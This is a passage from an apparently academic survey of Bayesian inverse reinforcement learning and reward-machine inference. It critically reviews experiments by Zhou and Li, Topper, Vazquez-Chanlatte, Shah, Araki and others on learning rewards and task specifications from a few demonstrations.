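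Jeon and colleagues make more use of their posterior by keeping five discriminators and training the policy on the average of their scores. They move the discriminators' weights towards probable regions with a method that also keeps the five apart. On five simulated robot control tasks, this took far fewer environment steps than ordinary GAIL. Averaging makes a difference in their case because a neural network's output is not linear in its weights. But an average is not always the better choice. They cite Choi and Kim, who in 2011 found cases where the expert's behaviour is optimal under the posterior's most probable reward but not under its mean reward.

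### A prior shared across tasks

"Hierarchical" has another meaning in Bayesian statistics, where it usually refers to a prior that several related problems share. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, applied that idea to IRL. In their model, each demonstration has its own reward function, either because the tasks differ or because several experts do the same task with different preferences. All the reward functions come from one unknown distribution, which has its own prior, called a hyperprior. A demonstration from one expert changes beliefs about that distribution, and through it beliefs about every other expert's reward function. Zhou and Li's model has one task and one set of hole values, so no information passes between tasks.

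Sharing helps most when each expert provides little data. Suppose 20 experts each attach their own value to opening a door. The values vary around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a single demonstration reveals an expert's value with a typical error of 0.2. If both spreads are known, the typical errors of three ways to estimate the individual values are:

| Method | One demonstration each | Ten demonstrations each |
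|---|---|---|
| Estimate each expert separately | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| Use one value for all 20 | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Shared prior | 0.098 | 0.054 |

With one demonstration each, the shared prior gives 20% weight to the expert's own demonstration and 80% to the group's average, which halves the error of separate estimates. With ten demonstrations each, it gives 71% to the expert's own data, and sharing adds little. Using one value for all experts works almost as well when each gives one demonstration, but more data barely improve it because the experts differ.

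Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's experiments follow this pattern. They gave each task one demonstration of 50 steps and compared their method with a version that assumed a single reward behind all the demonstrations. As the number of tasks grew, their method, with its shared prior, did better, while the single-reward version slowly got worse. The test favours their method because they drew the rewards from the kind of hierarchical model it assumes. They also call the usual Boltzmann model of the expert awkward and hard to justify, and offer an alternative in which the prior describes how far the expert's policy falls short of optimal. The alternative took more computation per sample but was much more efficient when the demonstrations were long.

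A shared distribution with a single centre describes a population badly if the experts fall into distinct types. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process prior, which groups demonstrations by reward and infers the number of groups. Each demonstration either joins an existing group, with probability proportional to the group's size times how well its reward explains the demonstration, or starts a new one. On a 10 × 10 grid with coloured objects, the method correctly grouped all 20 demonstrations, ten from experts who sought red objects and avoided blue ones and ten from experts who did the opposite.

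The rewards it found for the two groups were less convincing. With all reward weights scaled to length 1, the average distance between true and inferred weights was 1.36, close to the 1.41 between two vectors at right angles. A single reward fitted to everyone was closer, at 1.19. With a third type of expert, the method still found the right number of groups, but it often put demonstrations in the wrong group. One grid had no blue objects, so the experts who preferred blue could only avoid red, and their paths overlapped with those of the third type, a problem that no choice of prior can fix.

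Some methods make part of the reward identical across experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) argues that Bayesian IRL wastes data because by default it learns a separate reward for every expert. The paper assumes that all experts pursue the same reward and differ only in how heavily they discount the future.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also share information between experts, but without Bayesian inference. They assume that the action preferences of all N experts are mixtures of a small number k of shared patterns, with different weights for each expert. An expert can then skip a state, as long as the experts who visit it differ enough to reveal all the patterns there. For example, if a commuter never uses a certain train line, other commuters' choices can show how that person would value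 it. The slow step of turning behaviour into rewards runs once per pattern instead of once per expert, which made the method up to 13 times faster than separate fits for 128 experts. Their guarantees do not cover the approximation that allows this speedup, though in their tests it did little harm to the recovered rewards.

A symbolic reward machine could also use a prior shared across experts. Several experts on KeyCorridor could each have their own eight hole values, drawn from a common distribution. A single demonstration from a new expert would then only need to show how that expert differs from the rest. If none of the experts closes a door, the estimate for the door-closing hole would still come from the prior and the constraints.

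## Experiments with one to ten demonstrations

Zhou and Li tested their method on three MiniGrid tasks. For each task they supplied a symbolic reward machine, its constraints and ten demonstrations, and ran Algorithm 1 in a small version of the environment. They then fixed the inferred values and used the finished machine to train new agents in larger versions.

| Task | Holes | Inference | Larger versions |
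|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 5 | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
| KeyCorridor | 8 | 7 × 7 grid | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids |
| ObstructedMaze | 12 | Two rooms | Nine rooms |

Objects and doors change places in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

The DoorKey machine has two working nodes, one for before the door is unlocked and one for after, and the same five holes as the earlier reward program. One of its constraints looks misprinted. Zhou and Li say it keeps the penalty for closing a door mild, but the printed inequality makes that penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking the door. Like the earlier program, the machine also limits the total penalty to the unlocking reward, so under the printed inequality it would apply the penalty at most once.

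### Baselines and score

Two of the baselines, GAIL and GAN-GCL, are adversarial methods that learn from the same demonstrations. Both represent the reward with a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input. Zhou and Li gave them the same recurrent reward network and hyperparameters as their own method, so the baselines had memory, but they lacked the event detectors, nodes, counters and constraints.

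The other baselines, plain PPO, AGAC and RIDE, use no demonstrations and train on the environment's own reward. AGAC adds an incentive to explore and had the best previous results on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. RIDE adds a reward for actions that affect the environment. Zhou and Li also used PPO and AGAC to train the policy in line 4 of their own method.

They scored every agent by the environment's reward, averaged over a series of episodes. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) gives the MiniGrid formula. An agent that succeeds after n steps receives

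1 − 0.9 n/n_max,

where n_max is the step limit, and an agent that fails receives 0. An average of 0.8 therefore requires success in more than 80% of episodes. If the agent always succeeds, it corresponds to using 22% of the allowed steps on average. An average of 0.7 requires success in more than 70% of episodes, or 33% of the allowed steps if the agent always succeeds.

This score measures success at the task, not similarity to the expert. Zhou and Li had no correct hole values to compare with the ones they inferred, and they do not report how closely the trained agents reproduce the expert's behaviour. Their results can show that the inferred values are useful for training, but not that the expert was pursuing them.

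### From ten demonstrations to one

With ten demonstrations, Algorithm 1 trained agents to high returns in all three small environments. It needed fewer environment steps than PPO or AGAC did with the environment's reward. The returns of GAIL, GAN-GCL and RIDE stayed close to zero in all three. Zhou and Li show the difference in steps as training curves but do not quantify it in the text. For each task, they report only the better of two network designs for the agent, one with memory and one without.

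Zhou and Li then reduced the number of demonstrations and counted the steps until the average return passed 0.8 for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, or 0.7 for ObstructedMaze. One demonstration was enough to pass these thresholds on every task, with either PPO or AGAC, and they report that the reduction did not affect performance. This test measures when an agent reaches the threshold, but not whether it stays above it.

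The result for ObstructedMaze conflicts with Zhou and Li's earlier work. Their 2021 study of reward programs found that performance on the same two-room maze changed little with six demonstrations and dropped drastically with fewer. They suggested that the task's complexity might be the reason. But the 2022 study used the same task with nearly the same rules and constraints, so the difference must come from the new inference method, the way performance was measured, or chance. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. The evidence that one demonstration is enough is firmer for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where both studies found this.

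### Larger environments

In the larger environments, Zhou and Li trained new agents from scratch using the inferred reward machine. On the larger DoorKey grid and both larger KeyCorridor grids, these agents reached higher returns in significantly fewer steps than agents trained on the environment's reward, according to the main text of the 2022 paper.

The appendix reports a less favourable result on what appears to be the 10 × 10 KeyCorridor grid. Training with the inferred machine took a number of steps "comparable" to training on the environment's reward. It is therefore unclear whether the machine speeds up training at that size, though the resulting agents performed well.

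ObstructedMaze shows a limit of inferring values in a small environment. Zhou and Li filled in each of their three machines for it in the two-room maze:

| Machine | Looks back after an unlocking | Caps the rewards for doors |
|---|---|---|
| SRM1 | Yes | No |
| SRM2 | No | Yes, at the reward for finding the target |
| SRM3 | No | No |

SRM1 performed best in the two-room maze and worst of the three in the nine-room maze. Zhou and Li suggest that its rule for cancelling past rewards leaves too few rewards for an agent to learn from when the maze is large. They used SRM2 for their main comparison in the nine-room maze, where it trained agents more efficiently than the environment's reward did.

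Looking back does not always lead to failure in the large maze. In 2021, a reward program with the same rule outperformed methods trained there on the environment's reward. But an engineer who had compared the three machines only in the small maze would have picked the one that transferred worst. Algorithm 1 cannot detect this, because it searches for the best values within one machine and does not evaluate how the machine will behave elsewhere.

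### Removing the constraints or the inference

Zhou and Li also tested weaker constraints with ten demonstrations. In one test they removed all the constraints. In another they constrained only the sign of each hole, which determines whether the value is a reward or a penalty, and dropped every rule that compares two or more values. In a further test they kept all the constraints but used no demonstrations. They filled the holes with random values that satisfied the constraints and used these values directly in the larger environments.

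| Condition | DoorKey | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | – | Similar return, fewer steps | Similar return |
| No constraints | High return, more steps | No high return | No high return |
| Random values within the constraints | Some improvement over the environment's reward | No success | – |

The first two rows show comparisons with the full method. In the third row, the inferred values did much better than the random ones on both tasks.

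On KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, ten demonstrations were not enough to find good values when the signs were unknown. One possible reason is that a wrong sign early in training prevents the agent from generating the data needed to correct it. If the machine initially penalises the agent for picking up the key, the agent learns to avoid the key and then seldom unlocks a door or reaches the target, so the sampler gets few examples of these later events.

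With the sign constraints in place, the other rules mattered little, including those that stop an agent from profiting by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. The inference evidently found values that avoided such loops, although the sign constraints did not rule them out. Zhou and Li think the full constraints may exclude some good values, which would explain why KeyCorridor took fewer steps without them. In their 2021 study, the comparison favored the full constraints, and training on KeyCorridor was less stable with sign constraints alone. Together, the two results give no clear reason to prefer the full constraints.

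When Zhou and Li removed the constraints, the demonstrations had to determine everything about the values, including their signs, and the method succeeded only on DoorKey. That success is weaker evidence for the inference than it seems, because PPO can also learn the 8 × 8 version from the environment's reward alone. In the 2021 study, the version without constraints needed almost as many steps as PPO. This suggests that the demonstrations produced a usable reward, but that learning from it was no faster than learning from a reward for reaching the goal.

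The failure of random values on KeyCorridor is better evidence that the inference contributes something, since the random and inferred values share the same machine, constraints and learning algorithm. But Zhou and Li tried only three sets of random values per task, produced by training the sampler on the constraint penalty alone. That penalty stops changing the values once they satisfy the constraints, so the three sets probably cover little of the permitted range. Random values were also less harmful in the 2021 results. With the KeyCorridor program, agents learned more slowly with random values than with the environment's reward, but they still learned. In the nine-room maze, agents with random values kept up early in training and then tended to get worse.

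### Why one demonstration can be enough

A symbolic reward machine has few unknown values to infer, and one successful demonstration provides evidence about most of them. To complete KeyCorridor, an expert normally has to open a door, pick up the key, unlock the door, drop the key and pick up the target. These are five of the eight events with unknown values, and nine more demonstrations mostly repeat them in other layouts.

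The remaining events are closing a door, dropping an unused key and picking up a used one. An efficient expert does none of these, in one demonstration or in ten, so the evidence about them comes from the learner, which does all three while it explores. The network f therefore gives these steps low scores, and the sampler lowers the corresponding values. The learner's exploration supplies half of the data for the inference. This data cannot show whether the expert objects to an action or just had no need for it, but the distinction hardly affects the score on these tasks.

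Algorithm 1 also trains f, which has at least tens of thousands of weights, on the same one to ten demonstrations, so the small number of unknowns cannot be the whole explanation. GAIL trains a network of the same design to supply its reward. With ten demonstrations, that network is trained on expert steps from only ten layouts, and it can probably recognise those steps by details of the layouts that are unrelated to the task. A policy trained on such a reward learns little that is useful in a new layout. The network f can also rely on irrelevant details, but Algorithm 1 trains the policy on the machine's rewards, and the machine gives the same reward for unlocking a door in every layout. Whatever f has memorised about particular rooms can therefore affect the policy only by changing one of the eight values.

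This protection comes from the hand-built structure, which also contains the goal. The structure includes a detector for picking up the target, which is the event that the environment rewards, and a constraint that gives this event the largest value. The agent therefore trains on a reward for the same event that determines its score. GAIL and GAN-GCL had to discover from raw observations that the target matters. Their failure shows how hard the tasks are without that knowledge, but it is little evidence of whether Zhou and Li's inference is better than another way of setting the values.

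Zhou and Li point out in their conference talk that their machines give relatively sparse rewards, while the baselines use or generate dense ones. Frequent rewards might be expected to help an agent learn faster, so the machines' advantage must come from which events they reward.

Millions of environment steps are also part of the explanation, but they are not sufficient, since GAIL had the same learning algorithm and a comparable opportunity to practise, and it failed. AGAC can learn KeyCorridor from the environment's reward without demonstrations if it has enough steps. For an engineer who already has that reward and a fast simulator, using a demonstration shortens training but requires building the machine.

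The ablations separate these causes only in part:

- The random values show that the structure and constraints are not enough on KeyCorridor. But the inferred values had the benefit of both the demonstrations and a long training run in the small environment, so the test does not show which of the two made the difference.
- In a further test, Zhou and Li cut the demonstrations from ten to one on DoorKey without constraints and on KeyCorridor with signs alone. The number of steps to reach a return of 0.8 did not change much. The longer constraints therefore do not explain why nine of the ten demonstrations were unnecessary.
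- No experiment varies the amount of practice while holding the rest fixed, because the number of steps is the quantity that Zhou and Li measure.

The most important missing comparison is with a baseline that is given the same structure. For example, GAIL could receive the machine's current node and the detected events as inputs, or Abbeel and Ng's method could learn a weight for each event. If either did as well from one demonstration, the structure would explain the result rather than the hierarchical inference.

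A test with no demonstrations would be just as informative. An engineer could try many sets of values in the small environment, using as many steps in total as Algorithm 1, and keep the set that earns the most environment reward. Trying three random sets falls far short of such a search. If the search performed as well as the inferred values, the single demonstration would be adding little.

### Later results on the same tasks

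No independent replication of the 2022 experiments appears to have been published. Some later work on the same tasks provides evidence about how much the structure matters.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to DoorKey without a reward machine. Their newer method, PAGAR, represents rewards with neural networks and considers all those that fit the demonstrations nearly as well as the best one. It trains one policy to score as high as possible under the current reward and a second policy that it will output. PAGAR searches for the reward under which the output policy trails the first policy by the most, then trains the output policy to reduce that gap. A reward that fits the demonstrations but doesn't capture the task then has less influence, because the output policy must also do well under the other rewards.

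On a 6 × 6 DoorKey grid, PAGAR learned a high-performing policy from one demonstration, in significantly fewer steps than VAIL, a variant of GAIL. Learning from one demonstration therefore does not require hand-built structure, at least on a small grid with one key and one door. The PAGAR study does not include a comparison with the symbolic machine or a test on KeyCorridor, where the need for structure is probably greater. It also contains a proof that learning from only a few representative demonstrations can, with high probability, lead to a policy that does much worse than the expert under the expert's true reward. The high return from one demonstration on a few grids is consistent with this proof, which concerns what can happen in general.

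A good structure may also be enough without demonstrations. In 2025, Creus Castanver and colleagues reached near-perfect returns on KeyCorridor without any, using a reward machine that a language model had written, including its reward values. Their agents had two advantages over Zhou and Li's. They received a description of the machine's current node as input, and they trained on the environment's reward as well as the machine's. The result shows that KeyCorridor can be solved without an expert, but not that reward values are easy to choose when the agent cannot see the machine's current node.

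## Inferring the whole machine

Zhou and Li's inference starts from a machine whose nodes and transitions an engineer has already drawn. Other methods infer this structure as well. They still need a labelling function, so someone has to decide beforehand which events could matter, but an algorithm works out which sequences of events the task requires. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the algorithm can observe rewards.

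### Learning from observed rewards

In much of the work on learning reward machines, the agent receives the true reward at every step but doesn't know the rule that produces it. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) keep a hypothesis machine and train an agent on it with QRM. After each episode, they compare the rewards the environment gave with those the hypothesis predicts for the same labels. If the two differ, they store the episode as a counterexample and compute the smallest machine that reproduces every stored reward sequence.

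This procedure converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough. In one test, a car had to stop at intersections on ordinary roads but not on priority roads, and it received a reward only for reaching its destination without breaking these rules. The agent found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while Q-learning and a hierarchical learner still received almost no reward after two million.

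The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can be useless when the agent sees only part of its environment. In the cookie world described earlier, the agent earns 1 for eating a cookie, so a machine with a single node predicts every reward correctly. But that machine doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore chose machines by how well they predict what the agent will encounter next. For each pair of node and current label, they counted how many different labels had followed that pair. They searched for the machine that minimized the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all recorded steps. A node that means "the cookie is in the blue room" lowers the sum because it rules out finding a cookie in the red room.

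Agents with these learned machines behaved almost optimally in two of three such worlds, where agents with recurrent networks made little progress. The criterion depends only on which events are possible, so it can miss an event that only changes how likely others are, such as pressing a button that switches off a force pulling the agent away from its goal.

Both methods can check a hypothesis against every new episode. Xu and colleagues compare its rewards with the observed ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues search for a new machine when they see a label that should be impossible under the current one, and they set the machine's rewards to the observed averages. A learner with only demonstrations can still try new sequences of events, but it doesn't observe their rewards, so its only evidence is what the expert chose to do.

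### Scoring a candidate machine

Topper and colleagues extended Bayesian IRL to this harder case. Their demonstrations record the usual states and actions, plus the sequence of labels the expert had observed up to each action, so the data are triples (s, λ, a) of state, label history and action.

A candidate machine R with n nodes and m labels consists of two n × m tables. One gives the next node for each node and label, and the other gives the reward. The user fixes n in advance and supplies the finite set of possible rewards, for example 0 and 1. Scoring a candidate takes four steps:

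1. Run each label history λ through the candidate to find the node it leads to.
2. Form the product of the environment and the candidate, and solve it for the optimal Q-values.
3. Use the Boltzmann model to find the probability of the expert's action at that state and node.
4. Multiply these probabilities together, and multiply the result by the candidate's prior probability.

In symbols, with Q(s, λ, a, R) for the Q-value at the node that λ leads to,

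P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [exp(α Q(sᵢ, λᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Σₐ exp(α Q(sᵢ, λᵢ, a, R))].

The same triple can correspond to different nodes under different candidate machines. In the patrol task in the small building, suppose the expert has visited rooms A and B and now enters room C from the hall. When the expert makes this choice, the four-node patrol machine is at u₂, where the Q-value is 1.42 for entering C and 1.15 for entering any other room. With α = 10, the model gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.83.

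Another candidate machine gives a reward of 1 for every visit to D and has only one node, so the history makes no difference. Under this machine, entering D has a Q-value of 5.26 and entering any other room has a Q-value of 4.26, so the probability of entering C is about 0.00005. A single choice to enter C therefore strongly favours the patrol machine. Scoring the patrol machine requires the label history, because the best move from the hall depends on the current node.

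The prior favours simple machines. Each entry of the reward table has a probability of 3/4 of being zero, and each entry of the transition table has a probability of 3/5 of leaving the node unchanged, with the rest split evenly among the other options. In a machine with three nodes and two possible rewards, including zero, each additional nonzero reward or transition to another node divides the prior probability by three. Topper and colleagues first tried a uniform prior but found the one favouring simple machines more useful.

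### One best machine instead of an average

Topper and colleagues did not use the posterior mean, which Bayesian IRL can use for ordinary rewards, because it is unclear how to average several machines. Node numbers are only labels. If coffee leads to node 2 in one machine and node 4 in another, the average destination is node 3, which may have nothing to do with coffee.

One could instead run the machines side by side and average their rewards, but the combined machine would need a node for every combination of their nodes. For ten machines with three nodes each, that could be as many as 59,049 nodes.

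They therefore search for a single best machine by simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes changes to it. At first, each table entry changes with probability 1/2, and this probability falls until a proposal changes only one or two entries. When the search changed one entry at a time from the start, it got stuck, because an improvement often requires several changes at once. The search excludes machines with unreachable nodes and the machine whose rewards are all zero.

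Standard simulated annealing uses the same acceptance rule as Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, except that it raises the posterior ratio to the power 1/T. The temperature T starts high, so that the search accepts almost any candidate, and then falls.

This rule made the prior almost irrelevant. Topper and colleagues set α to 50 so that the true machine would stand out from its rivals. With thousands of observed actions, even similar machines then have vastly different likelihoods, and only a high temperature lets the search move between them. On one task, T never fell below 200. At that temperature, a prior ratio of 3 becomes 3^(1/200), or about 1.006. They therefore applied the temperature only to the likelihood and accepted a move from R₁ to R₂ with probability

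min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁)).

A prior ratio of 3 now counts in full at any temperature. The final choice among all the machines tried uses the same kind of score, with T at its minimum, so the chosen machine may not be the most probable one under the posterior given above. At T = 200, 25,000 observed actions weigh as much against the prior as 125 would without the temperature. The balance between fit and simplicity therefore depends on a setting the user has to tune.

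### What the search found

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grids. In the recharge grid, the agent must reach a charging station without touching lava. If it gets wet, it must dry off before recharging. In the coffee grid, it must bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The third grid adds a choice between strong coffee, worth 2 on delivery, and weak coffee, worth 1.

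| | Recharge | Coffee | Strong or weak coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, fixed in advance | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrated episodes | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Steps per episode | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Candidates tried per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner could outscore the expert because the expert sometimes chose poor actions, while the learner fully optimised the inferred reward. For each grid, Topper and colleagues ran the search three times and kept the machine with the highest score. They give no results for the other two runs, so it is unclear how often a single run succeeds.

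The inferred coffee machine was correct. The machine for strong and weak coffee had one wrong transition. If the agent stepped on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the machine moved to the node for weak coffee instead of ending the task. An agent following the best policy never does this, so the error did no harm.

The recharge machine has a more serious error. It rewards the agent for recharging while wet. The expert rarely got wet, so even 1,000 episodes contained little evidence about this rule. The learner still scored perfectly because the best route in that grid avoids water. In a grid where the shortest route crossed water, an agent trained on this machine would have no reason to dry off before recharging.

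In 2025, Shehab and colleagues replaced the random search with constraint solving, which allows guarantees about the result.

### Specifications that a trajectory passes or fails

Another group of methods infers a specification, a rule that each complete trajectory either satisfies or violates. Used as a reward, a specification gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it cannot express that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee. But specifications are easy to combine. An agent that must satisfy both "reach the charger" and "avoid lava" cannot make up for touching lava by reaching the charger sooner.

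Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, show how a numerical reward can fail here. They used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for a grid with lava and charging tiles, and an agent optimising it behaved correctly. When they removed one charging tile, the agent went through the lava under the same reward and discount factor.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extend a method that Shah's group introduced in 2018. They write specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Every candidate formula has three parts:

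- conditions that must always hold, such as avoiding collisions
- subtasks that the agent must eventually complete
- pairs of subtasks that the agent must complete in a particular order

The user lists the possible conditions and subtasks, and the inference determines which conditions, subtasks and orders belong to the task. The user also chooses a prior for the orders, which can require one fixed sequence of all the subtasks, allow several independent sequences, or allow a branching structure in which one subtask must come before several others.

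The likelihood depends on how many requirements a formula has. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, each additional requirement in one doubles that formula's likelihood relative to the other. A formula that the demonstration violates gets a very small probability. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) relates the doubling to the size principle, under which the more restrictive of two hypotheses is more likely when the data fit both.

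This rule can turn coincidences into requirements. Suppose the order of plate and cup does not matter when setting a table, and people choose it at random. Three demonstrations have a one in four chance of all showing the same order. If they do, the likelihood would be eight times higher for a formula that requires this order than for one that allows either. With ten demonstrations, the chance that all show the same order falls to 1 in 512. More demonstrations therefore help only if the people giving them vary the choices that the task leaves to them.

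Shah and colleagues report more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications, in a synthetic domain and in setting a real dinner table. Their method returns a probability distribution over formulas, which can also be used to estimate the probability that a new attempt is acceptable. But the likelihood doesn't account for the environment, so a requirement that is impossible to violate doubles the likelihood just as much as one that takes skill to meet.

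### Comparing the expert with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by comparing the expert with an agent that acts at random. Let p be the share of the N demonstrations that satisfy a specification, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If p is at least q, the logarithm of the specification's posterior probability is, up to a constant,

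N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

If p is below q, the specification is ruled out, on the assumption that the expert does at least as well as chance.

A specification that nothing can violate gains nothing from the demonstrations, because p and q are both 1. Relative to that baseline, the probability of a specification that all five demonstrations satisfy rises by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 if random actions satisfy it half the time, and by a factor of 100,000 if they satisfy it only 10% of the time. In the 10% case, the factor is still about 900 if one of the five demonstrations fails, so a single mistake by the expert does not rule out the true task.

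In their experiment, the agent already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava. The method had to infer from five demonstrations that the agent must also dry off between getting wet and recharging. It chose this rule from 930 candidate specifications in about 95 seconds. When one specification implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one always scores at least as high, so the search can skip computing q for the other.

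This model suits environments where actions have predictable outcomes. When outcomes are unpredictable, it treats the expert as if they could foresee accidents. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrects this by using causal entropy, described earlier. In one example, the only demonstration shows the agent slipping and failing its task. The true task was less likely than no task under the older model, but more than three times as likely as any alternative tested under the new one.

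They also compared eight candidate specifications on six demonstrations, one of which failed. The log-likelihoods below are relative to an agent with no task:

| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| No task | 0 |
| Recharge, and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
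| All three requirements (the true task) | 27 |

The true task is about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up. The results also show that a requirement cannot be judged alone. On its own, "avoid lava" scores worse than no task, but adding it to the other two requirements raises the score from 15 to 27. However, the researchers had already done most of the search by limiting the candidates to eight. They did not settle how to choose candidates or set their prior probabilities, though they considered good priors essential for learning from only one or two demonstrations.

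### An automaton from one or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, addressed the choice of candidates. Their method searches over all finite automata that accept or reject sequences of tile colours, without a list of formulas written in advance. It learns by inventing examples of success and failure:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with all the examples so far. At first there are none.
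2. Work out how an expert would probably act if this automaton described the task, and find where the demonstration departs most from that prediction.
3. Take an alternative path from that point and reverse the automaton's verdict on it, so that a success becomes a failure or the reverse.
4. Add this path to the examples and repeat.

Suppose an agent slips into water, then detours to a drying tile before heading for the charger. If the current automaton requires only reaching the charger and avoiding lava, the detour is surprising because the agent could have gone straight to the charger. The method therefore marks the direct path as a failure. The smallest automata consistent with this new example include one that requires drying off first.

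The search uses simulated annealing to decide whether to keep each new automaton. It minimises the automaton's size plus the improbability of the demonstrations under that automaton. Every ten rounds, the search returns to one of the best automata found so far, in case an invented example was wrong.

In one experiment, the method received two complete demonstrations and no other knowledge of the task. In the other, it received a single unfinished demonstration and was told that the task included recharging and avoiding lava. It learned the drying rule both times. The second search found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds, and both searches finished within ten minutes.

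Topper and colleagues used a version of the same task, and their method missed the drying rule after 1,000 episodes. The difference in results reflects what the demonstrations showed more than how many there were. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used only one or two demonstrations, but one showed the agent getting wet and drying off, which Topper's expert rarely did. They also simplified the data by deleting blank tiles and merging repeated colours, and their method only had to separate success from failure. Topper and colleagues report a single data size for each grid, so we don't know how few episodes their method would need.

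### Inferring the number of nodes

*Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) treats all the nodes, transitions and rewards as unknown. Like Zhou and Li's model, its model is hierarchical in the sense that the unknowns form layers. At the top is the number of nodes, which can range from four to twice the number of labels. Below it are the transition probabilities between nodes and a reward for each node. These determine a policy, and the policy determines the probability of the expert's actions. Variational inference approximates the posterior over all the layers together.

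Such a model easily gets stuck on a poor solution, so Araki and colleagues start it from a rough automaton. To get it, they count how often each sequence of labels occurs in the demonstrations and find automata of different sizes that reproduce these frequencies. The error drops sharply at the right number of nodes, which gives a prior for that number. This prior comes from the same demonstrations as the likelihood, so the data are used twice and the posterior may look more certain than it should.

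The model also assumes one goal node with a positive reward and one trap node with a negative reward. Its prior favours automata in which obstacles lead to the trap.

With 500 or 550 demonstrations per task, the learned agents succeeded in at least 99.9% of new test cases on three tasks: packing a lunchbox, opening a cabinet that might be locked, and driving. A recurrent network trained on 6,000 to 9,000 demonstrations succeeded in 59% to 90% of them. Training the Bayesian model took between 1.4 hours and 7.5 days.

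In the driving task, the agent behaved correctly but had learned the wrong rule. The true rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. In the learned automaton, the car could reach its goal only after encountering a green light. Every demonstration happened to include a green light, so the data didn't contradict this rule. Under this automaton, the car could never reach its goal on a road without traffic lights.

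A person can find such an error by reading the automaton and then correct it. Araki and colleagues tested this kind of editing on a robot arm. They changed a few transitions in the cabinet automaton so that the robot would fetch the key before checking the lock, and it did so in 17 of 20 attempts. The failures were mechanical, such as a dropped object.

### Asking a teacher

The errors in the recharge and driving automata concern sequences of events that the expert rarely or never produced. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the algorithm can query a teacher about such sequences. It uses L*, a standard method for learning an automaton from queries. Each query is a sequence of subgoals, such as "trees, then barrels, then buildings". The teacher carries out the sequence in the environment, reports whether it completed the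 task, and gives several demonstrations of the sequence if it did.

Once L* has enough answers, it proposes an automaton. The algorithm forms the product of this automaton and the environment, then uses maximum-entropy IRL to train a neural network that gives a reward for each state, node and action. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the algorithm looks for a sequence on which the automaton and the environment differ, and starts another round of questions.

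In the hardest of three tasks, a simulated aircraft had to visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order meant failure. An early automaton accepted the right order but also let the aircraft recover from mistakes. Further questions corrected it, and no task took more than three rounds. On ten new layouts, the final policy completed the hardest task in 96% of attempts.

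For comparison, Memarian and colleagues gave ordinary IRL a memory of which types of region the aircraft had visited. This version succeeded in only 11% of attempts, because its memory cannot distinguish the first visit to the buildings from the last. On the easiest task, which needs less memory, it succeeded in 93%, against 95% for the full method.

Topper and colleagues object that the teacher's answers implicitly provide reward information. Each answer does reveal the true outcome of a sequence, so the method falls between learning from rewards and learning from behaviour alone. Unlike demonstrations, the questions also require the teacher to carry out sequences that fail. This is harmless in a simulator but could be expensive or dangerous with a real aircraft.

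### What each method needs

All of these methods need a labelling function. The table lists what else the user or teacher supplied in the experiments, the number of demonstrations, and what each method returned.

| Method | Supplied besides labels | Demonstrations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topper and colleagues | Environment model, number of nodes, possible rewards | 100 to 1,000 | One reward machine |
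| Shah and colleagues | Possible conditions and subtasks | Acceptable attempts, optionally also unacceptable ones | Distribution over formulas |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2017 | Environment model, 930 candidates, part of the task | 5 | One specification |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia | Environment model, 8 candidates | 6 | A likelihood for each candidate |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2021 | Environment model, in one test also part of the task | 1 or 2 | Automata with relative scores |
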